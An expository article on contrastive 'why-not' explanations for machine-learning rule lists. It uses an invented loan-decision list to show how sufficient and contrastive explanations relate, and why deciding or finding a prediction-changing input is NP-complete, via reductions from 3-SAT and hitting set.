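# Why-not questions for rule lists: why deciding whether a prediction can be changed is NP-complete

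## Rule lists and why-not questions

A rule list, also called a decision list, is an ordered list of IF-THEN rules that assigns each case to a class. The first rule in the list that applies to a case determines its prediction. Machine-learning software can produce rule lists from data, and some researchers recommend them for high-risk decisions because a person can read every rule.

Someone who receives an unwelcome prediction may ask why they didn't get a different one. A full answer either gives a change to the case that would alter the prediction or shows that none would. A person can read a single rule in seconds, but deciding whether such a change exists is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose solutions can be checked quickly.

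### A list with seven rules

Each rule in a rule list has a set of conditions and a prediction. A condition tests one feature of the case, as in a=1, and a rule applies when all its conditions hold. The last rule has no conditions, so it gives the prediction when no earlier rule applies. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) includes this default rule in its definition so that every case gets a prediction.

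The running example is an invented rule list for loan applications. It uses four yes/no features, a, b, c and d, with 1 for yes and 0 for no.

- R1: IF a=0, b=0, c=0 THEN refuse
- R2: IF a=1, b=0, d=0 THEN refuse
- R3: IF b=1, c=0, d=1 THEN refuse
- R4: IF a=1, c=1, d=0 THEN refuse
- R5: IF a=0, c=1, d=1 THEN refuse
- R6: IF a=0, b=1, d=0 THEN refuse
- R7: IF a=0, c=1, d=0 THEN refuse
- Default rule: OTHERWISE grant

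Suppose an applicant has the value 0 on all four features, written 0000. This is the starting input, whose prediction is in question. R1 applies, so the prediction is "refuse".

Breaking any one of R1's conditions does not change the prediction. Changing a gives 1000, where R2 applies. Changing b gives 0100, where R6 applies, and changing c gives 0010, where R7 applies. Changing d has no effect on R1. Four features allow only sixteen inputs, so the table below covers them all. Each cell shows the first rule that applies.

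| | c=0, d=0 | c=0, d=1 | c=1, d=0 | c=1, d=1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a=0, b=0 | R1 | R1 | R7 | R5 |
| a=0, b=1 | R6 | R3 | R6 | R5 |
| a=1, b=0 | R2 | grant | R2 | grant |
| a=1, b=1 | grant | R3 | R4 | grant |

Exactly four inputs lead to "grant": 1001, 1011, 1100 and 1111. Each is a flip for the applicant at 0000, meaning a change to the starting input that changes the prediction. The nearest, 1001 and 1100, each change two features.

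Checking a rule list's prediction is much easier than finding a change to the case that would flip it, and this ease is a large part of why people call rule lists interpretable. Anyone can trace which rule applied to a case, and that rule looks like the reason for the prediction. *No silver bullet* (2023), a paper critical of the term "interpretable", cites the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin for the idea that an interpretable model is its own explanation. It also points out that the term has no rigorous definition, which is one source of the dispute over whether hardness results count against using it for rule lists.

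### Why, and why not

A why question is about what made the prediction come out as it did, while a why-not question is about why the prediction was not another one. When there are only two predictions, "why refuse?" and "why not grant?" concern the same fact but need different answers. The answer to the first is a set of present feature values that guarantee the refusal, and the answer to the second is a change to the features that would flip the prediction, or a proof that no such change exists. *No silver bullet* notes that the second can also be phrased as a "how" question: how would the features have to change for the prediction to change? Work on helping people overturn decisions about them is called actionable recourse.

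The interest in why-not questions comes from philosophy and psychology. Tim Miller's survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) introduced computer scientists to the observation that people who ask why something happened usually expected something else. For example, an applicant who expected to get a loan wants to know why it was refused rather than granted. The philosopher Peter Lipton called the expected alternative the foil. According to *Rethinking Explanations* (2026), he defined a contrastive explanation as one that cites the causal difference between the fact and the foil.

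A flip gives less information than Lipton's causal difference. It identifies a change that would reverse the decision, but doesn't compare the reasons for refusing with the reasons for granting. Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025) want that comparison made explicit. In *Why this and not that?*, they treat "Why P but not Q?" as a request for causes of both P and Q, set side by side. A flip is enough for an applicant who wants to know what to change, and the complexity results for rule lists concern flips.

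### Sufficient and contrastive explanations

Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021) state exact definitions of both kinds of answer for rule lists in *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists*. Here, v is the starting input, vⱼ is its value on feature j, and f(x) is the prediction on an input x.

A set S of features guarantees the prediction if keeping those features at their present values forces the result, whatever the other features do:

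> for every input x: if xⱼ = vⱼ for all j in S, then f(x) = f(v).

A sufficient explanation is a set of features with this property that loses the guarantee if any feature is dropped. It is also called an abductive explanation, or AXp.

A set C of features can flip the prediction if some change confined to those features does so:

> there is an input x with xⱼ = vⱼ for all j outside C, and f(x) ≠ f(v).

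A contrastive explanation, or CXp, is a set with this property and, again, no superfluous member.

For the applicant at 0000, the contrastive explanations follow from the four inputs that lead to "grant". Reaching 1001 requires changing {a, d}, 1100 requires {a, b}, 1011 requires {a, c, d}, and 1111 requires all four features. The last two sets contain {a, d}, so they include features that don't need to change. The contrastive explanations are therefore {a, b} and {a, d}.

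The sufficient explanations are {a} and {b, d}. Every cell in the top half of the table, where a=0, is a refusal, so a=0 alone guarantees the prediction. Together, b=0 and d=0 also guarantee it, because R1 or R7 applies when a=0 and R2 applies when a=1. Neither b=0 nor d=0 is enough alone, since 1001 has b=0, 1100 has d=0, and both lead to "grant".

These answers differ from the rule that applied, R1, which tests a, b and c. R1's conditions guarantee refusal, but b and c are superfluous, and the other sufficient explanation uses d, which R1 doesn't test. The conditions of a rule further down a list may not even guarantee the prediction. *No silver bullet* gives a list with six features in which the second rule applies because the second, fourth and sixth features equal 1. If the first and third features also became 1, the first rule would apply instead and give the opposite prediction. A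 correct reason has to rule that out, and in this case the irreducible one consists of the third, fourth and sixth features.

A set hits a family of sets if it shares at least one feature with every member, and it is a minimal hitting set if removing any of its features stops it from doing so. The sufficient explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, and vice versa, so each family determines the other. For example, the minimal hitting sets of {a, b} and {a, d} are {a} and {b, d}, and the minimal hitting sets of {a} and {b, d} are {a, b} and {a, d}.

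A set S of features guarantees the prediction exactly when it includes at least one feature from every contrastive explanation. If S misses some contrastive explanation entirely, changing the features in that explanation flips the prediction and leaves S untouched, so S does not guarantee the prediction. Conversely, if S does not guarantee the prediction, then changing some features outside S flips it, and those features include a contrastive explanation that S misses. The sufficient explanations are therefore the minimal sets that include a feature from every contrastive explanation, where minimal means that no feature can be removed. An argument of the same form shows that changing a set of features can flip the prediction exactly when the set includes a feature from every sufficient explanation, because any sufficient explanation left unchanged would guarantee the prediction.

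*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) established this duality for classifiers, and *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) traces it to an older result in model-based diagnosis, the study of which faulty components explain a system's misbehaviour. The duality also holds when features have more than two values and rules give different predictions. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva illustrate it with a list over five features, each with values 0, 1 and 2. The first rule predicts "negative" if features 1 and 2 both equal 1, the next predicts "positive" if feature 3 differs from 1, and the default rule predicts "negative". With all features at 1, the sufficient explanations are {1, 2} and {3}, and the contrastive ones are {1, 3} and {2, 3}. Knowing which features to change no longer determines their new values, since feature 3 could change to 0 or 2. In practice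 this is not a problem, because any method that shows a set can flip the prediction by producing an example input also supplies the new values.

If a rule list gives the same prediction on every input, no contrastive explanation exists, and the empty set is the only sufficient explanation because the prediction holds whatever values the features take.

### Four versions of the question

"Can this prediction be changed?" is ambiguous, and the difficulty of answering depends on the reading.

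In its broadest form, the why-not question is whether any change to the input would change the prediction. Since every feature may change, only the starting input's prediction matters, so 1100 answers the question for every refused applicant, not just the one at 0000. The question is therefore whether the list gives the same prediction on all inputs. Ordyniak and colleagues call this the homogeneous model problem and base many of their hardness proofs on it.

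Applicants usually cannot change everything, so a more practical question is whether a flip exists when only some features may change and the rest keep their starting values. For 0000, no flip exists if only b, c and d may change, because a=0 guarantees refusal. There is also no flip if only a and c may change, because b and d stay at 0. A flip does exist if a and b may change. In general, no flip exists exactly when the fixed features include a sufficient explanation.

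One can also ask whether changing at most k features can flip the prediction. For 0000, the answer is no for k=1 and yes for k=2. A smallest change flips the prediction by altering as few features as possible. A contrastive explanation has no superfluous features, but it can be larger than a smallest change. For example, an applicant at 0010 has two contrastive explanations, {a, d} and {a, b, c}. Ordyniak and colleagues therefore treat finding an explanation with no superfluous features and finding one of at most a given size as separate problems.

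Finally, the applicant may want the flip itself. Finding one is at least as hard as the yes/no question, since a flip answers that question. Given a way to answer the question about allowed features, it is not much harder. The procedure starts with all four features allowed and tries withdrawing them one at a time. Without a, no flip from 0000 is possible, so a stays. A flip is still possible without b, and then without c as well, so both are withdrawn. Withdrawing d would leave only a, and changing a alone does not flip the prediction, so d stays. The result is {a, d}, and changing both gives 1001. After the first question, with all features allowed, the procedure needs at most one more question per feature. It works because allowing more features never removes a flip. *No silver bullet* places this property at the core of algorithms for computing contrastive explanations.

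When a rule list has more than two possible predictions, each version also has a form that requires a particular outcome, such as "grant", instead of any change from the current one.

### SAT, NP-completeness and reduction

Checking every input answered every question about the running list, but the number of inputs doubles with each added yes/no feature, reaching about a trillion at forty features. Complexity theory studies whether a problem has a method that avoids such growth. A method counts as fast if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem's description, such as the square or cube. P is the class of yes/no problems that have a fast method.

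NP is the class of yes/no problems for which a proposed solution is fast to check. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of deciding whether Facebook has 300 users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group only requires looking up 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying all groups of that size. Deciding whether a rule list has a flip is in NP for a similar reason. Given a proposed flip, one can read down the list once and see whether the prediction differs. The definition requires a fast check only for yes-answers. A "no" has to account for every input, and there may be no short way to check it.

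Many hardness proofs start from a problem in logic called SAT. Its variables can be true or false, and a literal is a variable or its negation. A clause joins literals by OR, so it is true when at least one of them is, and a formula joins clauses by AND, so it is true when all of them are. SAT asks whether some assignment of true and false makes the formula true. Take

> (p OR q) AND (NOT p OR q) AND (NOT q OR r).

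Making q and r true satisfies all three clauses, whatever p is. If we add a fourth clause, (NOT q OR NOT r), no assignment satisfies all four. The first two clauses force q to be true, the third then forces r to be true, and the fourth forces r to be false. In 3-SAT, every clause has three literals.

A reduction from problem A to problem B is a fast translation that turns every instance of A into an instance of B with the same yes-or-no answer. If B had a fast method, we could solve A quickly by translating it into B, so B is at least as hard as A. Translating why-not questions into SAT shows that they are no harder than SAT and lets us solve them with SAT software. Showing that they are at least as hard as SAT requires the opposite translation, from arbitrary formulas into why-not questions about rule lists.

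A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and every problem in NP reduces to it. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that SAT is NP-complete. Later proofs could be much shorter, because reducing SAT to a new problem in NP is enough to show that the new problem is NP-complete. Fortnow estimates that tens of thousands of problems are equivalent in this way. If any of them has a fast algorithm, they all do, and P = NP.

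Whether P equals NP was still unknown in December 2026, after a year in which several famous conjectures were settled. In his post of 3 December, Fortnow called the question the biggest open problem in mathematics now that the Riemann hypothesis has a proof, and he did not expect to see it resolved in his lifetime. He believes that P ≠ NP. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence that P ≠ NP at 96%, up one percentage point after the proof of its algebraic counterpart, VP ≠ VNP.

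Aaronson had earlier lowered his figure from 97% to 95% because of a result about 3-SAT. Many hardness claims used to rest on the exponential-time hypothesis, the conjecture that every method for solving 3-SAT with n variables needs about 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above zero. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the exponent in the new algorithm's running time is on the order of n·log log n/√(log n), which grows a little more slowly than n. The running time still outgrows every fixed power of n, so the result does not settle P versus NP, but calling a problem "NP-complete" no longer justifies saying that it "takes exponential time".

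NP-completeness concerns methods that must be fast on every instance, so some instances may still be easy. Fortnow observes that even if P ≠ NP, SAT solvers could work well on the problems people care about.

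## Why deciding whether any change works is NP-complete

The broadest why-not question, whether any change to the input gives a different prediction, is in NP because a proposed change can be checked by running the list once on the new input. This takes at most one comparison per condition, or at most 21 for the seven loan rules. The remaining step in proving that the question is NP-complete is to show that it is at least as hard as 3-SAT.

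### Turning a formula into a rule list

The proof reduces 3-SAT to the why-not question. It must turn each formula into a rule list and a starting input such that a flip exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable, meaning some assignment makes it true.

A clause with three literals is false in only one case, when all three literals are false. For example, (p OR NOT q OR r) is false only when p=0, q=1 and r=0. Those are three conditions of the kind that a rule can test, so a rule can detect a false clause. The translation works as follows:

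1. Turn each variable into a yes/no feature, with 1 for true and 0 for false.
2. Turn each clause into a rule that applies exactly when the clause is false and predicts 0.
3. Add a default rule that predicts 1.
4. For the starting input, choose one clause, give its variables the values that make it false, and set all other features to 0.

The resulting list predicts 1 exactly when the formula is true. If an assignment makes every clause true, none of the clause rules applies, and the default rule predicts 1. If it makes any clauses false, their rules apply. All clause rules predict 0, so the list predicts 0 regardless of their order.

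The starting input makes a clause false, so its prediction is 0. A flip is therefore an input with prediction 1, which is an assignment that makes the formula true. So a flip exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

Step 4 must not require solving the formula, and it doesn't, because making one clause false only requires setting its three literals to false. These settings can conflict only if the clause contains both a variable and its negation. Such a clause is always true, so the translation can delete it beforehand. If no clauses remain, the formula is satisfiable, and the translation can output any fixed list and input that have a flip.

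For these lists, finding a change that flips a prediction from 0 to 1 can be as hard as SAT, but finding one that flips it from 1 to 0 is easy, because the change only has to make one clause false. In the loan list, for example, an applicant at 1111 gets "grant" and could lose the loan by changing a, b and c to 0, which makes R1 apply.

The translation is fast because it writes one condition for each literal, so the why-not question is NP-complete. Computational Complexity mentions several equivalent problems, including colouring a map with three colours so that neighbouring countries differ. We could write the colouring requirements as a formula and translate it into a rule list. Any change that flips the prediction would then give us a valid colouring.

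The list has one feature per variable, so running times for 3-SAT carry over to it, including that of the algorithm that refuted the exponential-time hypothesis. According to Computational Complexity, this algorithm works for clauses of any fixed length and can also count satisfying assignments. Applied to one of these lists, it would count the inputs with prediction 1.

### The loan rules as a formula

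The loan list has the form that this translation produces, with "refuse" for 0 and "grant" for 1. Each of its seven rules corresponds to a clause.

| Rule | Applies when | Clause |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | a=0, b=0, c=0 | a OR b OR c |
| R2 | a=1, b=0, d=0 | NOT a OR b OR d |
| R3 | b=1, c=0, d=1 | NOT b OR c OR NOT d |
| R4 | a=1, c=1, d=0 | NOT a OR NOT c OR d |
| R5 | a=0, c=1, d=1 | a OR NOT c OR NOT d |
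| R6 | a=0, b=1, d=0 | a OR NOT b OR d |
| R7 | a=0, c=1, d=0 | a OR NOT c OR d |

The applicant's starting input, 0000, makes the first clause false. The four inputs that lead to "grant" are the four assignments that make all seven clauses true, so the formula is satisfiable and the applicant has a flip.

Adding a clause to the formula adds a rule to the list, which can remove flips. Suppose the lender inserts three more rules, one at a time, just above the default rule:

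- R8: IF a=1, b=0, d=1 THEN refuse
- R9: IF a=1, b=1, d=0 THEN refuse
- R10: IF a=1, b=1, c=1 THEN refuse

Their clauses are (NOT a OR b OR NOT d), (NOT a OR NOT b OR d) and (NOT a OR NOT b OR NOT c). The table shows how the answers for the applicant at 0000 change.

| Rules before the default | Inputs that lead to "grant" | Contrastive explanations | Sufficient explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 to R7 | 1001, 1011, 1100, 1111 | {a, b}, {a, d} | {a}, {b, d} |
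| R1 to R8 | 1100, 1111 | {a, b} | {a}, {b} |
| R1 to R9 | 1111 | {a, b, c, d} | {a}, {b}, {c}, {d} |
| R1 to R10 | none | none | the empty set |

R8 applies to 1001 and 1011, both of which used to lead to "grant", so changing a and d no longer works. Changing a and b still gives 1100, which leads to "grant". Changing only one of them does not help, because R2 applies to 1000 and R6 to 0100. The only other input that still leads to "grant" is 1111, which requires changing all four features, including a and b. So the only contrastive explanation is {a, b}.

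R9 applies to 1100 and 1110. R4 already applied to 1110, so the only new refusal is 1100. That leaves 1111 as the only input not refused, so the applicant, who starts at 0000, now has to change all four features.

R10 applies to 1110 and 1111, so no input leads to "grant" any more. The clauses show why without a check of all sixteen inputs. Suppose first that some input with a=0 leads to "grant":

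- Since R1 does not apply, b=1 or c=1.
- Since R6 and R7 do not apply, either of these requires d=1.
- Since R5 does not apply, d=1 requires c=0, so b=1.
- But R3 applies when b=1, c=0 and d=1, so the input leads to "refuse".

Now suppose a=1. R2 and R8 together apply to every input with b=0, so b must be 1. Avoiding R9 then requires d=1, and avoiding R10 requires c=0. R3 applies here too, so no change to the applicant's features can succeed.

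This argument uses every rule except R4. Deleting any one of the other nine would let some input reach "grant", so the applicant has to consider nearly the whole list to be sure that no flip exists.

The applicant could easily miss the effect of the new rules. R1 still applies to 0000, and none of the three new rules applies to 0000 or to any input that differs from it in one feature. Someone who tried changing each feature on its own would get the same results before and after the additions. But as the rules were added, the smallest change that flips the prediction grew from two features to four, and then no change could flip it.

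### The published proof

In *No silver bullet*, Joao Marques-Silva and Alexey Ignatiev use an intermediate problem, which they call TOGGLESOME, to prove that this why-not question is NP-complete. The input to TOGGLESOME is a formula and an assignment that makes at least one clause false, and the problem is to decide whether the formula is satisfiable. The assignment supplies the starting point that a why-not question has and SAT lacks.

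The paper's Proposition 4 states that TOGGLESOME is NP-complete. It is in NP because we can ignore the given assignment and check a proposed satisfying one. To prove hardness, we take any 3-SAT formula, set the variables in one clause so that the clause is false, and give the remaining variables random values. This doesn't change the formula, so the answer is the same as for SAT.

Proposition 5 then reduces TOGGLESOME to the why-not question, with the help of a new variable z. Suppose the formula has n clauses, numbered so that the given assignment makes clause 1 false. The rule list is:

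- Rules 1 to n, one for each clause: IF z=1 and the clause is false THEN 0
- Rule n+1: IF z=1 THEN 1
- Rule n+2: IF z=0 and clause 1 is false THEN 0
- Rule n+3: IF the first literal of clause 1 is true THEN 0
- Rule n+4: IF the second literal of clause 1 is true THEN 0
- Rule n+5: IF the third literal of clause 1 is true THEN 0
- Default rule: OTHERWISE 1

The starting input combines the given assignment with z=0. The first n+1 rules all require z=1, so the first rule that applies is rule n+2, which predicts 0.

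Only rule n+1 and the default rule predict 1, and the default rule never applies. If z=1, rule n+1 or an earlier rule applies. If z=0, either clause 1 is false and rule n+2 applies, or one of its literals is true and one of the next three rules applies. A prediction of 1 must therefore come from rule n+1, which applies only if z=1 and every clause is true.

The list computes "z AND formula". Since z does not occur in the formula, some input makes "z AND formula" true exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The proof is correct, but the list could be shorter. The prediction is 0 whenever z=0, so a default rule that predicts 0 could replace everything after rule n+1.

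We can also drop z. It guarantees that the starting input gets prediction 0, but the false clause can do that by itself. If we delete z=1 from the first n rules and make rule n+1 the default, we get the shorter construction above. For the seven loan clauses, the published construction has 13 rules, including the default, over five features, while the shorter one has eight rules over four features.

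No rule in the shorter construction has more than three conditions, whereas the clause rules had four each when they included z. The why-not question is therefore NP-complete even for lists whose rules have at most three conditions.

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev anticipate the objection that the default rule in their list can never apply. They reply that this does not restrict the result and sketch a more involved reduction based on two formulas joined by OR. The shorter construction avoids the objection because an input must reach the default rule for the prediction to flip. In both constructions, an unsatisfiable formula produces a list that gives the same prediction on every input, so the hardness result depends on allowing such lists.

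### Results from 2021

The shorter construction was published two years before this proof. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva used it to show that a different problem, which they call DLSAT, is NP-complete. DLSAT is the problem of deciding whether a rule list gives a chosen prediction on at least one input. Their reduction has one rule for each negated clause and a default rule with the other prediction, as in steps 1 to 3 above.

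DLSAT has no starting input, but this matters little when there are only two possible predictions. To find out whether a list ever predicts "grant", we can run it on any input. If it predicts "grant", the answer is yes. If it predicts "refuse", the answer is yes exactly when that input has a flip. The why-not result therefore follows almost immediately from the one for DLSAT.

Ignatiev and Marques-Silva also proved a hardness result for checking whether fixing some features guarantees a prediction. They start with a formula of a different shape, made of groups of literals, in which AND joins the literals within a group and OR joins the groups. The known hard problem is to decide whether some fixed values p make such a formula true whatever the other variables are. They build a list in three parts:

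- for each group, a rule that applies when the whole group is true and predicts 0
- a rule that applies when p holds and predicts 1
- a default rule that predicts 0

This list predicts 1 only when p holds and every group is false. Fixing p therefore guarantees prediction 0 exactly when p guarantees that the formula is true. Unless P = NP, there is no fast method for checking such guarantees.

From this they conclude that, unless P = NP, no fast method can find even one sufficient explanation either. The why-not construction gives the same result more directly. A sufficient explanation is empty exactly when no flip exists, so anyone who finds one for the starting input can tell whether the formula is satisfiable by checking whether the explanation is empty.

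In *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers*, Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021) use this argument for sufficient explanations and the same translation for a why-not problem. They define a counterfactual explanation as an input reached by a smallest change. They proved that outputting one, or reporting that none exists, is NP-hard for rule lists, meaning that a fast method for this task would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

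To ensure that the starting prediction is 0, the proof adds one new variable and one clause to the given formula. The clause is false only when all the variables, including the new one, are true. The starting input sets every feature to 1, so it makes this clause false. If the original formula is satisfiable, a satisfying assignment with the new variable set to 0 makes the extended formula true. If the original formula is unsatisfiable, so is the extended one. The proof relies on a 1987 theorem by Ronald Rivest to turn the extended formula into a rule list.

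For the original seven-rule loan list, this would mean adding a feature e and a rule that predicts "refuse" when all five features are 1. The starting input would be 11111. Changing e to 0 would stop the new rule from applying and change the prediction to "grant", since 1111 satisfies the seven original clauses.

Audemard and colleagues state their result for the closest flip, but their proof never uses closeness. It only separates formulas for which some flip exists from those for which none does, so it already shows that the existence question is hard. Proposition 5 in *No silver bullet* states that result explicitly and adds that the problem is in NP. *No silver bullet* notes that the result could also be obtained from the earlier work on sufficient explanations, and presents its own proof as more direct.

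### Where the difficulty comes from

Rule order explains why following a list is easy but steering an input to a particular rule can be hard. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva write the requirement for reaching a rule as a logical constraint. In words:

> Rule k determines the prediction exactly when all its conditions hold and, for every earlier rule, at least one condition fails.

We can check these requirements one at a time for a fixed input, but to find an input we have to satisfy them all at once. An earlier rule doesn't apply if at least one of its conditions fails, which is an OR. This must hold for every earlier rule, so the result is an AND of ORs, as in SAT. Each OR is easy to satisfy alone, but a change that stops one earlier rule from applying may make another apply.

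A flip only has to avoid the earlier rules that give the current prediction, since any other earlier rule already gives a different one. If the first rule in a list predicts "grant", for instance, a refused applicant can get the loan by meeting that rule's conditions, whatever the rest of the list contains. Reaching the loan list's default rule, by contrast, requires breaking every other rule.

A small list from Audemard and colleagues shows how a later rule can undo a change. It identifies common hollyhocks, a kind of garden flower:

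- IF the foliage is deciduous and the leaves are heart-shaped THEN hollyhock
- IF the foliage is not deciduous THEN not a hollyhock
- IF the flowers are large and the stem is light green THEN hollyhock
- OTHERWISE not a hollyhock

The first rule applies to a plant with all four features. Removing the heart-shaped leaves stops that rule from applying, but then the third rule applies and the prediction is still "hollyhock". Making the foliage non-deciduous also stops the first rule from applying, but then the second rule applies and changes the prediction. Only the later rules determine which change works.

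Ordyniak and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a smallest change by following these interactions. It takes each rule with a different prediction as a target and changes the features needed to meet that rule's conditions. If an earlier rule applies to the changed input, the algorithm tries each available feature whose change would stop the rule from applying. After each change, it checks the earlier rules again. It abandons an attempt when no such feature is available or when another change would exceed the allowed number.

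The algorithm does not need to change a feature back, because if a flip leaves that feature at its starting value, another sequence of changes will find that flip.

On the loan list with all ten added and original rules, the only target is the default rule. At 0000, R1 applies, so the search can change a, b or c. One sequence runs as follows:

| Change | New input | Rule that applies | Features left to break it |
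|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1000 | R2 | b, d |
| b | 1100 | R9 | d |
| d | 1101 | R3 | c |
| c | 1111 | R10 | none |

If the search changes d instead of b at the second step, it reaches 1001, where R8 applies. Changing b then gives 1101, and the search ends at 1111 as before. All seven possible sequences, including those that begin with b or c, end at 1111, where R10 applies and no unchanged feature remains.

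With only R1 to R7, the first sequence would have succeeded at 1100, after two changes. With the three extra rules, the search has to try every sequence. When each rule has three conditions, there are up to three choices at each step, so a search for a flip of ten features may have to try up to 3¹⁰, or 59,049, sequences.

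## Limits on which features may change and how many

If every feature may change, the answer to a why-not question is "no" only when the rule list gives all inputs the same prediction. Few people would use such a list. *No silver bullet* even rules it out at the start, by defining a classifier as a non-constant function. Under that definition a flip always exists, and the question that the paper proves NP-complete always has the answer "yes". (Its experiments are less strict, since they allow for classifiers that compute a constant function.)

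An applicant who knows of someone who got the loan may not need the definition. The applicant can compare that person's features with their own, and copying that person's values would flip the prediction.

### What remains hard when a flip exists

The 3-SAT proof still shows that no fast method can recognise every constant list unless P = NP. So someone given a list without examples has no reliable fast way to check that it is non-constant.

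A promise that the list is non-constant does not make a flip easy to find either. Suppose that a method found a flip for every non-constant list, in a number of steps no greater than the cube of the list's length. We could then solve 3-SAT as follows:

1. Translate the formula into a rule list and a starting input with prediction 0.
2. Run the method on them, and stop it when it reaches the step limit.
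3. If it has produced an input, run the list on that input.

If the prediction is 1, the input is a satisfying assignment. If the prediction is 0, or the method produces nothing, the list must be constant, because the method would have succeeded on any other list, and so the formula is unsatisfiable. The same argument works with any fixed power in place of the cube, so a fast method of this kind exists only if P = NP.

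*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) states a similar result for classifiers written as logical formulas. Every class must occur on at least one input, so a flip always exists, but finding one is still NP-hard. With n yes/no features, finding a flip takes at most n calls to a SAT solver.

An example from the other class removes this difficulty, but copying it may change far more features than necessary. Take the loan list with rules R1 to R8, and suppose the applicant at 0000 knows that someone at 1111 got the loan. Copying that person means changing all four features, but changing only the first two gives 1100, which also leads to "grant". The applicant would not find this by checking whether any single feature could stay unchanged, because 0111, 1011, 1101 and 1110 all lead to "refuse".

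If the lender adds R9, 1100 also leads to "refuse", and four changes are necessary. The known example and the four failed attempts are the same for both lists, so the applicant cannot determine from them whether four changes are needed.

Even when changing every feature is known to flip a prediction, no fast method can always tell whether some flip leaves a feature unchanged, unless P = NP. The proof starts with a 3-SAT formula and an input that makes one clause false, and reverses every value to get the opposite input. If the opposite input satisfies the formula, the formula is satisfiable and we are done. Otherwise, we translate the formula into a rule list that predicts 1 exactly when the formula is true, then add a rule at the top that predicts 1 on the opposite input only. Changing every feature of the starting input now flips its prediction. Any other flip is a satisfying assignment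 and leaves at least one feature unchanged. Since a contrastive explanation must be minimal, the set of all features is one exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. A fast method for finding even one contrastive explanation would therefore solve 3-SAT.

### Forbidding changes to some features

Fixing some features leaves a smaller list over the features that may change, and that list may well be constant even if the full list is not. The seven-rule loan list, for example, becomes constant when a stays at 0. A constant list is an ordinary case for a person with limited options, though it seemed too odd to matter for a whole list.

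A small addition to the 3-SAT translation shows that the question about allowed features is hard even when everyone can see a flip:

1. Translate the formula into a rule list and a starting input with prediction 0.
2. Add a new feature y, and put the rule "IF y=1 THEN 1" at the top.
3. Set y=0 in the starting input, and allow every feature except y to change.

Changing y alone would flip the prediction, but y must stay at 0, so the top rule never applies and only the list built from the formula matters. Changing the allowed features can then flip the prediction exactly when the formula is satisfiable. A proposed change is still quick to check, so the question is NP-complete, even when only one feature is forbidden and changing that feature alone is known to flip the prediction.

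In the loan example, y could record whether the applicant has a guarantor. Suppose the lender puts "IF y=1 THEN grant" above rules R1 to R10. An applicant at 0000 without a guarantor can see immediately that finding one would get them the loan. If they can't find one, no change to a, b, c and d will get them the loan, and proving this takes the same argument through nine rules as before.

Ignatiev and Marques-Silva's result on guarantees implies that the question about allowed features is hard. The rule for y also shows that the question remains hard even when a flip is known.

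### Limiting the number of changes

In the list with y, the smallest change is obvious, so we cannot use that list to prove that it is hard to decide whether at most k changes can flip a prediction. A proof can instead start from the hitting set problem, which is to decide whether some set of at most k elements contains at least one member of every set in a given family. Richard Karp proved in 1972 that this problem is NP-complete.

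The translation uses one feature for each element. For each set, it has a rule that predicts 0 when all the set's features are 0. The default rule predicts 1, and every feature in the starting input is 0.

An input reaches the default rule exactly when the features changed to 1 form a hitting set, meaning that every set contains at least one of them. The number of changes equals the size of the hitting set, so a flip with at most k changes exists exactly when a hitting set with at most k elements does. Because the hitting set problem is NP-hard and a proposed flip is quick to check, the question is NP-complete.

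In the hitting-set lists, too, changing every feature to 1 always flips the prediction. These lists therefore show that keeping the number of changes small is hard even when finding a flip is easy, which Audemard and colleagues' proof does not show.

Take the sets {p, r, s}, {p, r, t}, {p, u}, {q, r, s}, {q, r, t} and {q, w}. They produce this list:

- H1: IF p=0, r=0, s=0 THEN refuse
- H2: IF p=0, r=0, t=0 THEN refuse
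- H3: IF p=0, u=0 THEN refuse
- H4: IF q=0, r=0, s=0 THEN refuse
- H5: IF q=0, r=0, t=0 THEN refuse
- H6: IF q=0, w=0 THEN refuse
- Default rule: OTHERWISE grant

The applicant starts with 0 on all seven features. One change is not enough, because H3 and H6 share no feature. Changing p and q is enough, since p breaks the first three rules and q breaks the last three. The answer is therefore "no" for k=1 and "yes" for k=2.

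An applicant looking for quick progress would probably start with r, which breaks four rules, more than any other feature. That leaves H3 and H6, which take two more changes. Choosing u and w gives {r, u, w}. This is a contrastive explanation, because undoing any of the three changes brings back a refusal, but it is larger than {p, q}.

Finding some contrastive explanation is easy for lists of this kind, although finding the smallest change is hard. We can start with every feature at 1 and change features back to 0 one at a time, keeping each change that leaves the prediction at "grant". This procedure cannot get stuck as the applicant at 1111 did, because setting more features to 0 never stops a rule from applying.

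### How close a fast method can get

Since finding the smallest change that flips the prediction is hard, one might accept a change that is nearly as small. On the hitting-set lists, the greedy method changes, at each step, the feature that breaks the most remaining rules. If the list has m rules before the default, this method makes at most about ln m + 1 times as many changes as necessary, where ln is the natural logarithm. For 1,000 rules, the factor is just under 8.

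Irit Dinur and David Steurer proved in 2014 that, unless P = NP, no fast method for the equivalent set cover problem can guarantee a solution within a factor of (1 − ε) ln m of the smallest, for any fixed ε above zero. The same limit applies to rule lists because our translation makes the number of changes equal to the size of the hitting set.

For rule lists in general, the guarantee can be far worse. Suppose we translate a formula with 100 variables into a list and add 100,000 extra features that start at 0. The list's first rule predicts 1 when all the extra features equal 1. Changing all of them therefore flips the prediction, and any flip with fewer changes must satisfy the formula. If the formula is satisfiable, at most 100 changes are enough. A method that always returned at most 999 times the minimum number of changes would then return fewer than 100,000, and so reveal a satisfying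 assignment.

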